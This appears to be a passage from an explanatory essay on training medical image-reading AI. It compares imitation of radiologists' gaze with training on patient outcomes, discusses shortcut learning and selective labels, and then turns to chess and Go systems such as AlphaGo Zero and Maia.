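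GazeX also wrote reports for two public collections, and Lee and colleagues compared them with the radiologists' originals:

| Measure | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (overlap in single words) | 0.427 | 0.502 |
| ROUGE-L (longest sequence of words in common) | 0.315 | 0.398 |

These were the best scores among the models they compared, but sharing words with a report is a weak test of accuracy because "no nodule" and "nodule" differ by one word. A better test uses software to extract findings in 14 categories from the model's report and the original. It then calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's findings that are in the original with the share of the original's findings that the model included. GazeX scored 0.460 on MIMIC-CXR, but Lee and colleagues claim the highest F1 score only for IU X-ray.

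Lee and colleagues also compared GazeX with individual radiologists, counting a finding as correct if most of the radiologists had reported it. GazeX had more correct findings than one radiologist and nearly as many as each of three others. The radiologists had an advantage, because each of them had a vote on the correct answer. A test like this also can't show that a system is better than the majority. In one case, only one radiologist reported a shadow behind the heart, and GazeX pointed out the same area. Lee and colleagues present this as the model catching something other experts had missed. The majority rule would count it as a false alarm, and without a CT scan or a later diagnosis nobody can say which description is right.

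Lee and colleagues have not yet tested whether radiologists miss fewer abnormalities, raise fewer false alarms or work faster with GazeX. Their evaluation data included no rare diseases, and they have tried the model only on chest X-rays. It is also unclear whether GazeX uses the path it displays to reach its findings.

### Gaze as a protection against shortcuts

Hiding the corner of an X-ray keeps a model from learning to rely on a mark there. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, used radiologists' gaze to decide what to hide. They divided each image into 196 squares, kept the 49 that the radiologists had looked at most, and hid the others from every layer of the network except the last.

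They tested the method on 410 mammograms, with gaze data from one radiologist, and 1,170 chest X-rays, with gaze data from three. On the mammograms, accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 83.1% for a network of the same size trained without gaze data. On the chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung, gaze data raised accuracy from 81.2% to 85.6%. But the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones, fell slightly, from 74.5 to 74.1.

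The mammogram test set was about a fifth of 416 cropped images, so the gain of almost ten points comes from about eight images. ResNet-101, an older type of network, reached 92.1% without gaze data. The team also centered the test crops on the mass when there was one and cropped healthy breasts at random, so the correct answer influenced which part of the image the network received. The choice of squares did matter, since choosing them with the network's own attention map did not improve accuracy, and keeping one solid block around the most-viewed point lowered it to 79.5%.

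To check for shortcuts, Ma and colleagues compared heat maps of the areas each network relied on. By their own judgment, gaze data improved the map for 264 of the 410 mammograms. In 151 of these it corrected a focus on irrelevant areas, such as the edge of the image, and in the other 113 it strengthened the focus on the right area. This is weak evidence, because a network will rely less on areas that most of its layers don't receive. A stronger test, which Ma and colleagues did not run, would train the network on images with a known shortcut and then test it with the shortcut removed, or test it on images from a different hospital.

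*Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image* (2024) describes a later method that generates its own gaze maps, so it doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

### Mixed results from other systems

Adding gaze data can make a system worse. Luís, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Eye-Gaze Data into CXR DL Approaches*, added REFLACX heat maps to a network that locates five kinds of abnormality. The network then found a smaller share of each kind, and for fluid in the lungs the share fell from 41% to 3%. The team blamed noisy recordings, which included glances at the software's controls, and fixations that mostly didn't match the marked abnormalities. This fits the later finding that the right fixation is usually in the recording but hard to pick out.

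Beckmann and Risse (2026), in *FixationFormer*, kept the fixations as a sequence instead of merging them into a heat map, and gave the sequence to the model along with the image. They measured the accuracy of each input alone and of both together:

| Dataset | Gaze only | Image only | Image and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-Gaze | 60.0% | 81.5% | 84.1% |
| REFLACX | 50.6% | 64.9% | 70.1% |
| SIIM-ACR | 79.2% | 86.3% | 85.0% |

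Ma and colleagues took their chest X-rays from the SIIM-ACR collection. On this collection, the gaze-only model learned nothing and always gave the more common answer. A second way of combining gaze and image data reached 86.4%, practically the same as the image alone.

The two teams' results on SIIM-ACR may differ because Beckmann and Risse's image model had already been trained on a large collection of chest X-rays, while Ma and colleagues' had been trained on ordinary photographs. When Beckmann and Risse switched to a model trained on ordinary photographs, gaze raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.8% on SIIM-ACR and from 64.5% to 72.9% on CXR-Gaze. Gaze may therefore be most useful as a substitute for medical images the model hasn't seen, in which case its value will shrink as training collections grow.

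Gaze can also reveal the radiologist's opinion. On CXR-Gaze, a model given only the eye movements was right 60% of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three equally common categories. If the correct answers come from the same radiologists, as they do in REFLACX, a model can score well by inferring what the radiologist concluded. *GazeXPErT* (2026) has a similar problem with scans that show tumors by their uptake of a radioactive sugar. Gaze maps helped a model outline the tumors, although readers had spent less than 8% of their time looking at the tumors. The researchers warn that the same kind of readers drew the reference outlines, so the gaze and the outlines could share biases.

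The best evidence that viewing order matters comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning*. Their model, GazeWorld, learns to predict what the next place a radiologist looks at will contain, given the places already visited. It needs no gaze once it is trained. The researchers compared the radiologists' order with a random one, then tested the models on other collections without giving them any labeled examples. The scores are AUCs, for which guessing would give 50:

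| Test collection | Before gaze training | Random order | Radiologists' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (five conditions) | 56.6 | 52.3 | 58.1 |
| RSNA (pneumonia) | 58.1 | 51.6 | 62.8 |
| SIIM-ACR (collapsed lung) | 56.2 | 55.1 | 64.3 |

The radiologists' order was better than the random order on all three. But random-order training left the model worse than at the start, so the gap between the last two columns exaggerates the benefit. Training on the radiologists' order improved on the starting model by 1.5 to 8.1 points. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's output with all the available labels, the scores were much higher and the gain was two to three points. All the gaze data came from a single collection of recordings.

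### Whether expert gaze is worth copying

Radiologists don't share a single search procedure that a model could learn. According to Wu and Wolfe, even the eyes' path over one image tends to differ substantially each time someone views it. With CT scans of the lungs, some radiologists keep their eyes on one area while scrolling quickly through the slices, and others look around each slice before moving on. Researchers don't know which method is better. Many systems avoid the disagreement by copying one person. At least nine of the 31 papers that Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* used one radiologist's gaze.

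Experiments on teaching people suggest that knowing where to look may help more than knowing a search procedure. Van der Gijp and colleagues found only one randomized trial on teaching search strategies. It involved 75 novices, and the teaching had no significant effect on how well they detected abnormalities. But Mehta, Katamaneni and Awasthi (2026), in *RadAI*, cite an experiment in which novices watched a recording of someone else searching an X-ray before they looked for nodules on it themselves. Their detection score rose from 0.56 to 0.60. The recording showed likely locations on that X-ray, which a general strategy doesn't. Neural networks may not learn as people do, but direct evidence on them is limited, since GazeWorld is so far the only one of these systems to have compared the radiologists' viewing order with a different one.

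Radiologists also move their eyes because they see less well away from the point they are looking at, whereas a neural network receives the whole image at once. When researchers showed people chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, detection of nodules fell by half if the nodule was five degrees from where they were looking. An expert may also skip an area because the first glance, or experience of similar images, suggested that it was normal. A model that copies the skip could learn to ignore the area without any equivalent of the expert's judgment.

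Experts' mistakes are a more serious problem for high-stakes uses. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* cites an estimate that radiologists make errors on 33% of abnormal chest exams. If the radiologist never looked at a cancer, a method that hides unviewed areas could hide the cancer from most of the network.

If the radiologist did look at the cancer and dismissed it, the gaze recording contains a clue that the report lacks. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment that showed radiologists the places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything, and had a positive effect. But GazeX's training data would usually omit that clue, because the software collects fixations only from the moments before a radiologist mentions an abnormality. In the invented case of the former smoker, the three seconds spent on the nodule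 would not become a training target, since the radiologist never mentioned it. A developer could keep such fixations and pair them with the later biopsy result, though none of these systems does. This would teach a model that the nodule was a place to look and that the radiologist's conclusion was wrong.

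## Training image readers on patient outcomes

Imitation training could include outcomes by pairing a radiologist's eye fixations with later biopsy results. A simpler approach leaves out the radiologist's search and trains the model on images and what happened to the patients. The training label is then an outcome rather than a radiologist's opinion of the image. It can be a biopsy result, a cancer diagnosis within the next few years, the pain a patient reports, or death.

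Training on outcomes rewards a model for disagreeing with radiologists when they are wrong, but outcomes are also imperfect labels. A cancer diagnosed three years after a scan may not have existed on the day of the scan. Pain depends on more than the joint in the image, and death depends heavily on treatment.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which came out of research done decades ago on white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from problems inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

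In 2021, researchers tested the second possibility by training a network to predict pain from X-rays. They had 36,369 observations of 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and they kept 1,295 of those people for testing. Training minimized

(*Y* − *Ŷ*)² + λ Σⱼ (*C*ⱼ − *Ĉ*ⱼ)²

where *Y* is the patient's pain score, the *C*ⱼ are radiologists' scores for 19 features of the knee, including the standard grade, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The weight λ sets how much the second part counts. Pain was the main target, but the network also practiced predicting expert labels, so this was not pure outcome training.

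The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap in pain each severity score explained. Black patients' pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of it. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network explained 43%. The network also explained about twice as much of the gap between income groups as the grade did.

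A network of the same design, trained to predict the radiologists' grade instead, accounted for 87% of the variation in that grade. But even a perfect copy of the grade would have explained only 9% of the racial gap, because the grade lacked the information needed to explain more of it.

A network trained to predict pain could take a shortcut by inferring a patient's race or weight from the X-ray and predicting more pain without finding anything wrong with the knee. The researchers found that its predictions still tracked pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and that it outperformed the grade within each weight category. They also trained it on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, it explained 31% of the racial gap in pain at the new site, while the grade explained 7%. When the training set included no Black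 patients, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included them.

Nobody knows exactly what the network found in the images. The 19 features that radiologists score account for 73% of the variation in its predictions. A heat map shows that the network relied on the joint space and the surrounding area, but it doesn't show which features there indicate pain. The network explained only 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

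If surgeons used the predictions in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for a knee replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers had no data on whether the operation would help those patients. It is irreversible, and a surgeon could not check the reason for it by looking at the X-ray.

### Predicting cancers that radiologists can't see yet

Some tasks have no expert to imitate. A radiologist can look for cancer on a mammogram, but has little basis for judging which of two mammograms with no visible cancer belongs to a woman who will have cancer in three years. Developers can train a model for this task on mammograms labeled with the patients' later diagnoses.

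In 2021, Yala and colleagues introduced Mirai, a model that estimates breast cancer risk over the next one to five years. According to the review *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction*, they trained it on 205,440 negative and 5,379 positive examples, and it reached an AUC of 0.79. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, gives scores of 0.76 to 0.81 on a similar measure for test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan.

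Later comparisons have been less favorable to Mirai. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes one by Arasu and colleagues in which Mirai's AUC over five years was 0.67. That was better than the 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a traditional risk model, but only slightly better than the 0.63 to 0.65 for three models trained to detect existing cancers.

Part of the variation comes from which cancers are counted. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues tested Mirai on 20,187 Swedish screening exams in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026). Its AUC was 0.88 when the cancers included those that radiologists found at the same screening. It fell to 0.76 for *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, and to 0.71 for cancers diagnosed after at least one further screening. A high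 AUC for "predicting" cancer can therefore come largely from detecting tumors that are already visible.

Even so, 0.76 for interval cancers is well above the 0.64 that Wang and colleagues got from breast density, which doctors already use to decide who needs extra scans. The best model in their test, Transpara Risk, scored 0.81. Unlike Mirai, which is trained end to end, Transpara Risk calculates a score for breast texture, then combines it with breast density and the output of a separate cancer detector. Evidently, a model can perform well even when people choose its intermediate steps. But the two models also learned from different data, so their designs may not explain the difference in scores.

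Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai and three other risk models on 112,621 UK mammograms that radiologists had passed as clear (*Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*). They report the results without identifying which model got which. The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72, and the 4% of women with the highest scores included 10% to 20% of those who later had cancer. The scores could help a screening program decide whom to offer an extra scan, but they would be a poor basis for telling the other 96% that they are safe.

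Hospitals have begun to try Mirai on new patients. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, researchers calculated each woman's risk right after her mammogram and flagged the tenth with the highest risk. They estimated from past exams that about 60 in every 1,000 flagged women would have cancer. They used the score to select women for the study and not to guide how radiologists read the images, which limits the harm a wrong score can do.

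Sybil estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer over one to six years from a single low-dose CT scan, much as Mirai estimates breast cancer risk. Its developers trained it on about 15,000 scans from a US screening trial. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a review, reports an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.81 on outside data. But *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) reports an AUC of only 0.67 for cancer within a year. All of the patients in that study already had a persistent nodule, so Sybil could not raise its AUC by ranking them above people with clear lungs.

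Many of the patients also had a different type of scan from those in Sybil's training data, but excluding those patients raised the AUC only to 0.68. According to *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*, Sybil's scores also change with the settings used to turn raw CT data into an image, such as slice thickness, even though those settings have nothing to do with the patient's risk.

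### A randomized trial of AI-supported mammography

The strongest evidence that an AI image reader can help patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. According to the company's summary for the US Food and Drug Administration, reproduced in Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.0*, the software was trained on biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue. The cancer labels were therefore outcomes, but the normal labels must rest on something else, such as follow-up or a radiologist's reading. The developers also designed the software to look for calcifications (small calcium deposits) and soft-tissue lesions, which are categories radiologists use.

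*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure used in the MASAI trial. European programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and a random half of the women in the trial got this standard screening. For the other half, the Transpara software first scored each exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams getting each score. One radiologist read exams scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

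The table combines these results with the two-year follow-up of the same women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, with those found later counted as missed.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
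| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls that were false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened while doing 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly rose. The main question was whether screening with AI would miss more cancers. The team had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening passed this test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

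The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer surfaced in the next two years. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, though none of the increase was in the lowest grade. A biopsy can confirm that a cancer exists, but not that finding it early helped the patient. The trial was also limited to one country and one round of screening (AJMC, 2026).

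MASAI shows that software trained on biopsy-proven cancers can be safe and useful within a procedure designed around it. The trial tested a package of sorting, scores, marks and instructions, with radiologists making every decision. They knew which exams had AI support, and people can rely too heavily on such advice. The trial does not show that training on outcomes works better than training on radiologists' labels. For that comparison, both groups would have needed AI that differed only in its training labels.

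### Models that recognized the hospital

Shortcuts can make a model look more accurate than it is. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested networks trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

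The score of 0.931 was suspicious because the same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A model could therefore do well on the combined set by identifying where each image came from.

Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is enough to give a high AUC, which is the chance of ranking a random positive image above a random negative one. About 91% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative ones from the NIH. In about 73% of such pairs, the positive image is therefore from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images are from the same place, and guessing gets half of them right. This gives an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information about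 the lungs. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried the rule on their test set.

They then trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source, so covering the corners would not have solved the problem.

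To test whether the pneumonia models exploited such clues, the team built training sets of equal size and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the source predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on familiar hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. The pattern held when the NIH had the higher rate. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap in the last row is too large to attribute to chance.

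Ordinary testing did not reveal this because developers usually split one collection of images into training and test sets. The test patients are new, but the hospitals, machines and markers are the same, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test.

An even more extreme case arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models this way, with positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative ones from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

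DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways. Heat maps showed that the models relied on text markers, image edges and the diaphragm as well as the lungs. A second kind of network, trained to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, often added or removed the text markers. Finally, they edited the images directly. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 swaps using random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also made the model more likely to predict COVID-19.

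Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so testing a model at another hospital may not reveal them. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could score well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the model most.

Shortcuts like these can arise in any end-to-end training that scores only the final answer, whether the answer comes from an expert or a laboratory, so they aren't evidence against training on outcomes in particular. Zech and colleagues took their labels from radiologists' reports, so their models were copying experts' conclusions. In the Spanish data, the COVID-19 labels came from laboratory tests, and the loss of performance remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease. Shortcuts can also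 arise when a model copies an expert's actions, as with the driving policy that braked when the brake light was on.

Training on outcomes can introduce other shortcuts, because pain and survival depend on income, weight and treatment as well as on what the image shows. Radiologists' gaze data can direct a model away from irrelevant areas, but this doesn't help when the misleading clue is in the lungs themselves. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), COVID-19 models still picked up differences between data sources after researchers cropped the images to the lungs.

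The performance of newer models still depends to some extent on the equipment used. Rothwell and colleagues tested four models on mammograms from two manufacturers' machines. Three did about equally well on both, but the fourth had an AUC of 0.68 on one and 0.62 on the other.

### Biopsies follow suspicion

Training on outcomes has a further problem when experts decide whose outcomes to collect. Doctors take biopsies mainly from patients whose images already look suspicious. Statisticians call the resulting data *selective labels*, because the decision that a model is supposed to improve also determines which patients' outcomes it can learn from.

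The Swedish exams that Wang and colleagues used show how much this can matter. They counted a cancer as found at screening if the diagnosis came within 60 days:

| What happened after the mammogram | Exams | Label from biopsies prompted by screening | Label after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening led to a cancer diagnosis | 524 | Cancer | Cancer |
| Screening missed it, and a diagnosis came later | 217 | No cancer, or no label | Cancer |
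| No cancer diagnosis within two years | 19,446 | No cancer, or no label | No cancer |

If developers count everyone without a positive biopsy as healthy, training penalizes the model for flagging any of the 217 missed cancers. A model that learned these labels perfectly would find 524 of the 741 cancers (70.7%), as many as the radiologists did, and would get a perfect score on a test set labeled the same way. If the developers instead leave out everyone who had no biopsy, the training data omit all 217. In both cases, biopsies confirm every positive label, but the data include none of the missed cancers as positive examples.

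The harm from leaving missed cancers out of the training data depends on whether they look different from the ones radiologists find. If one radiologist misses a tumor because of fatigue, a model can learn to recognize it from similar tumors that others caught. This may be partly why software trained on biopsy-proven cancers helped radiologists find more cancers in the MASAI trial. But radiologists miss some cancers systematically. In Wang and colleagues' data, 82% of the interval cancers were in women with dense breasts, compared with 52% of the cancers found at screening. A training set labeled only with biopsies from screening would have too few examples of the cancers that are hardest for radiologists to see.

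Following patients for longer corrects some labeling errors. In RSNA's *BreastScreen South Australia (BSSA) screening mammography dataset*, a woman counts as healthy only if both her original mammogram and at least one later one raised no concern. That removes many missed cancers from the healthy group, but radiologists also read the later mammograms, so a tumor they overlook twice is still labeled healthy tissue. In the Swedish data, 1,085 of the exams with no cancer diagnosis within two years came from women who were diagnosed later, up to seven years after the mammogram. Labeling all of those exams as cancer could mislabel healthy tissue, since some of the tumors may not have existed yet.

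The knee study mostly avoided selective labels, because participants reported their pain regardless of what a radiologist thought of the X-ray. Cancer screening can't avoid them, because that would mean taking biopsies from women with no sign of disease. Using AI in screening changes who gets a biopsy, and the extra cancers it helps find can become training examples for the next model. But if radiologists come to rely on the software to decide whom to recall, the new biopsy data will leave out cancers the software tends to miss, as well as those radiologists tend to miss.

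## Whether imitation limits ability: chess and Go

Chess and Go allow a cleaner comparison of imitation and outcome training than medical data usually do, because medical labels contain errors and the systems differ in many ways at once. The rules of both games determine who won, ratings measure players' skill, and developers have trained similar networks in both ways.

The case that imitation limits ability has three steps:

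1. A perfect copy of an expert plays exactly as well as the expert.
2. Imitation rewards a system only for resembling the expert, so a better move earns no credit.
3. The most that imitation can achieve is therefore the expert's own level.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write more cautiously in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on performance. The argument works for a system that copies one player and does nothing else. But most systems learn from many players, and developers can change how a system chooses among the moves it has learned or have it look ahead before moving. The argument also assumes that the copy reaches the expert's level, which it may not.

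### Early chess programs

Researchers first tried to give computers an expert's search procedure by programming it rather than by training. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion, began developing a program called PIONEER around 1970. Reznitsky and Chudakoff describe it as an attempt to follow the techniques chess masters use to score positions, decide which moves to consider first and drop unpromising lines. PIONEER represented a position as groups of pieces, each piece with a path toward some goal.

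This *selective search* was supposed to examine only a few well-chosen positions. When the American programmer Ken Thompson visited Moscow in 1982, Botvinnik's team explained the method at length but could not show their guests the program, according to an eyewitness account published by ChessBase. The method fell short because computers became powerful enough to search comprehensively instead, according to a Google Arts & Culture note on Botvinnik's career.

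Thompson's machine, Belle, used special hardware to search deeply. At the 1980 computer world championship it tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and won the playoff convincingly. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search makes up for a lack of knowledge, though a single playoff is weak evidence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by combining extensive search with hand-written rules for evaluating positions.

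Nobody managed to build a good copy of a master's search, so PIONEER isn't evidence that such a copy would be limited to the master's level. Deep Blue beat the best human player without copying that player's search or learning from results. People supplied its rules for evaluating positions, and combining those rules with search let it play at a level no person could match.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

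In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to play Go better than any human, and its training began with imitation. One network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against itself. A second network learned to predict the winner of those games. A tree search used the first network to choose which moves to examine and the second to judge the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

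Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It learned by repeating a loop:

1. A network receives a position and the moves leading up to it. It outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights are random at first, so these outputs are useless.
2. Before each move, a *Monte Carlo tree search* runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, gets the network's estimate of who will win from there, and adds that estimate to the average for every move along the line.
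3. The program chooses a move according to how many simulations tried it.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its estimates closer to the actual results. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far, it generates the next games.

At each position in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

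*Q* + *cP*√*N*ₜₒₜₐₗ / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the average estimate for the move so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times simulations have tried it, *N*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the number for all moves together, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and there have been 100 tries. Move A has a probability of 0.5, an average of 0.10 and 80 tries, so it scores 0.16. Move B has a probability of 0.1, an average of 0.05 and only 4 tries, so it scores 0.25. The next simulation tries B, even though A looks better so far. In this way the search can discover that the network underrated a move.

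Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training then minimizes

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where *z* is the result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's estimate of it, and π(*a*) and *p*(*a*) are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move *a*. The second part is the same kind of score that behavior cloning uses. AlphaGo Zero's network is therefore an imitator too, but it imitates its own search. In any one round, it can at best match that search. A better network then makes the next search stronger, so the limit rises each time.

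The final network was much stronger with search, with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 when it just played its most probable move. The Elo scale rates players by their results, and a lead of 200 points corresponds to about a 75% chance of winning.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had started from human games but still exceeded human level, winning 60 online games against top professionals and losing none. It also used hand-designed inputs that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so the match does not isolate the effect of starting from human games.

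Silver and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on amateurs' games. They tested how often each network picked the move that a professional had played. The network trained on human games matched 54.3% of the moves, and AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network matched 49.0%. Although it was worse at predicting experts' moves, the self-taught player was much stronger at Go, and had beaten the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

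That result fits the second step of the ceiling argument. It would be stronger evidence if the human games had come from professionals, since a network that copies amateurs may be limited by what amateurs know. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard sequences of corner moves and later favored variations that professionals had not known. Training that rewards only resemblance to existing games does not reward a network for finding new variations.

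AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. As *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains, AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and volunteers still train an open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Leela's April 2026 rating as 3,444, below the 3,652 of Stockfish, a program in the tradition of Deep Blue. Leela has also won tournaments against Stockfish since its early days.

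Stockfish also derives partly from human knowledge. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network that evaluates positions in Stockfish 16 learned from an earlier version that used human rules of thumb. A system can therefore start from human knowledge and still reach superhuman play.

### Models that aim to play like people

Maia is a chess model built to predict the moves a person would play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine versions, each trained on games from the free chess website Lichess between players in a different 100-point rating range, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Maia uses a network like Leela's but does no search.

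The team first tested whether weakening a strong program makes it play more like a person. They limited Stockfish to 15 search depths and checked how often each version chose the same move as human players. The stronger versions generally predicted players' moves better, even those of weak players. Weakened versions of Leela were about equally accurate at every player rating, while each Maia was most accurate for players rated near those whose games it was trained on.

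Later models are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced Allie, which also considers the earlier moves in the game and predicts how long a person will think. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, which uses a network designed around the geometry of the board. They compared the models on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess:

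| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

*Otter* (August 2026) reports state-of-the-art accuracy in predicting human moves with only 15.3 million parameters. It attributes this to modeling the game's history and the players' use of time. No model can predict every move, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. *Maia-2* found bad moves especially hard to predict because they are more random than good ones.

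Surprisingly, this randomness leaves the models stronger than the players they learned from, a difference that Maia Chess, the project's software page, warns about. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues later found that Maia performed at a rating of 2138 in games against people rated around 2500, although its strongest version had learned from players rated below 2000.

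### How a copy can beat the players it learned from

Suppose three independent advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. A majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such advisers, a majority is right about 98% of the time.

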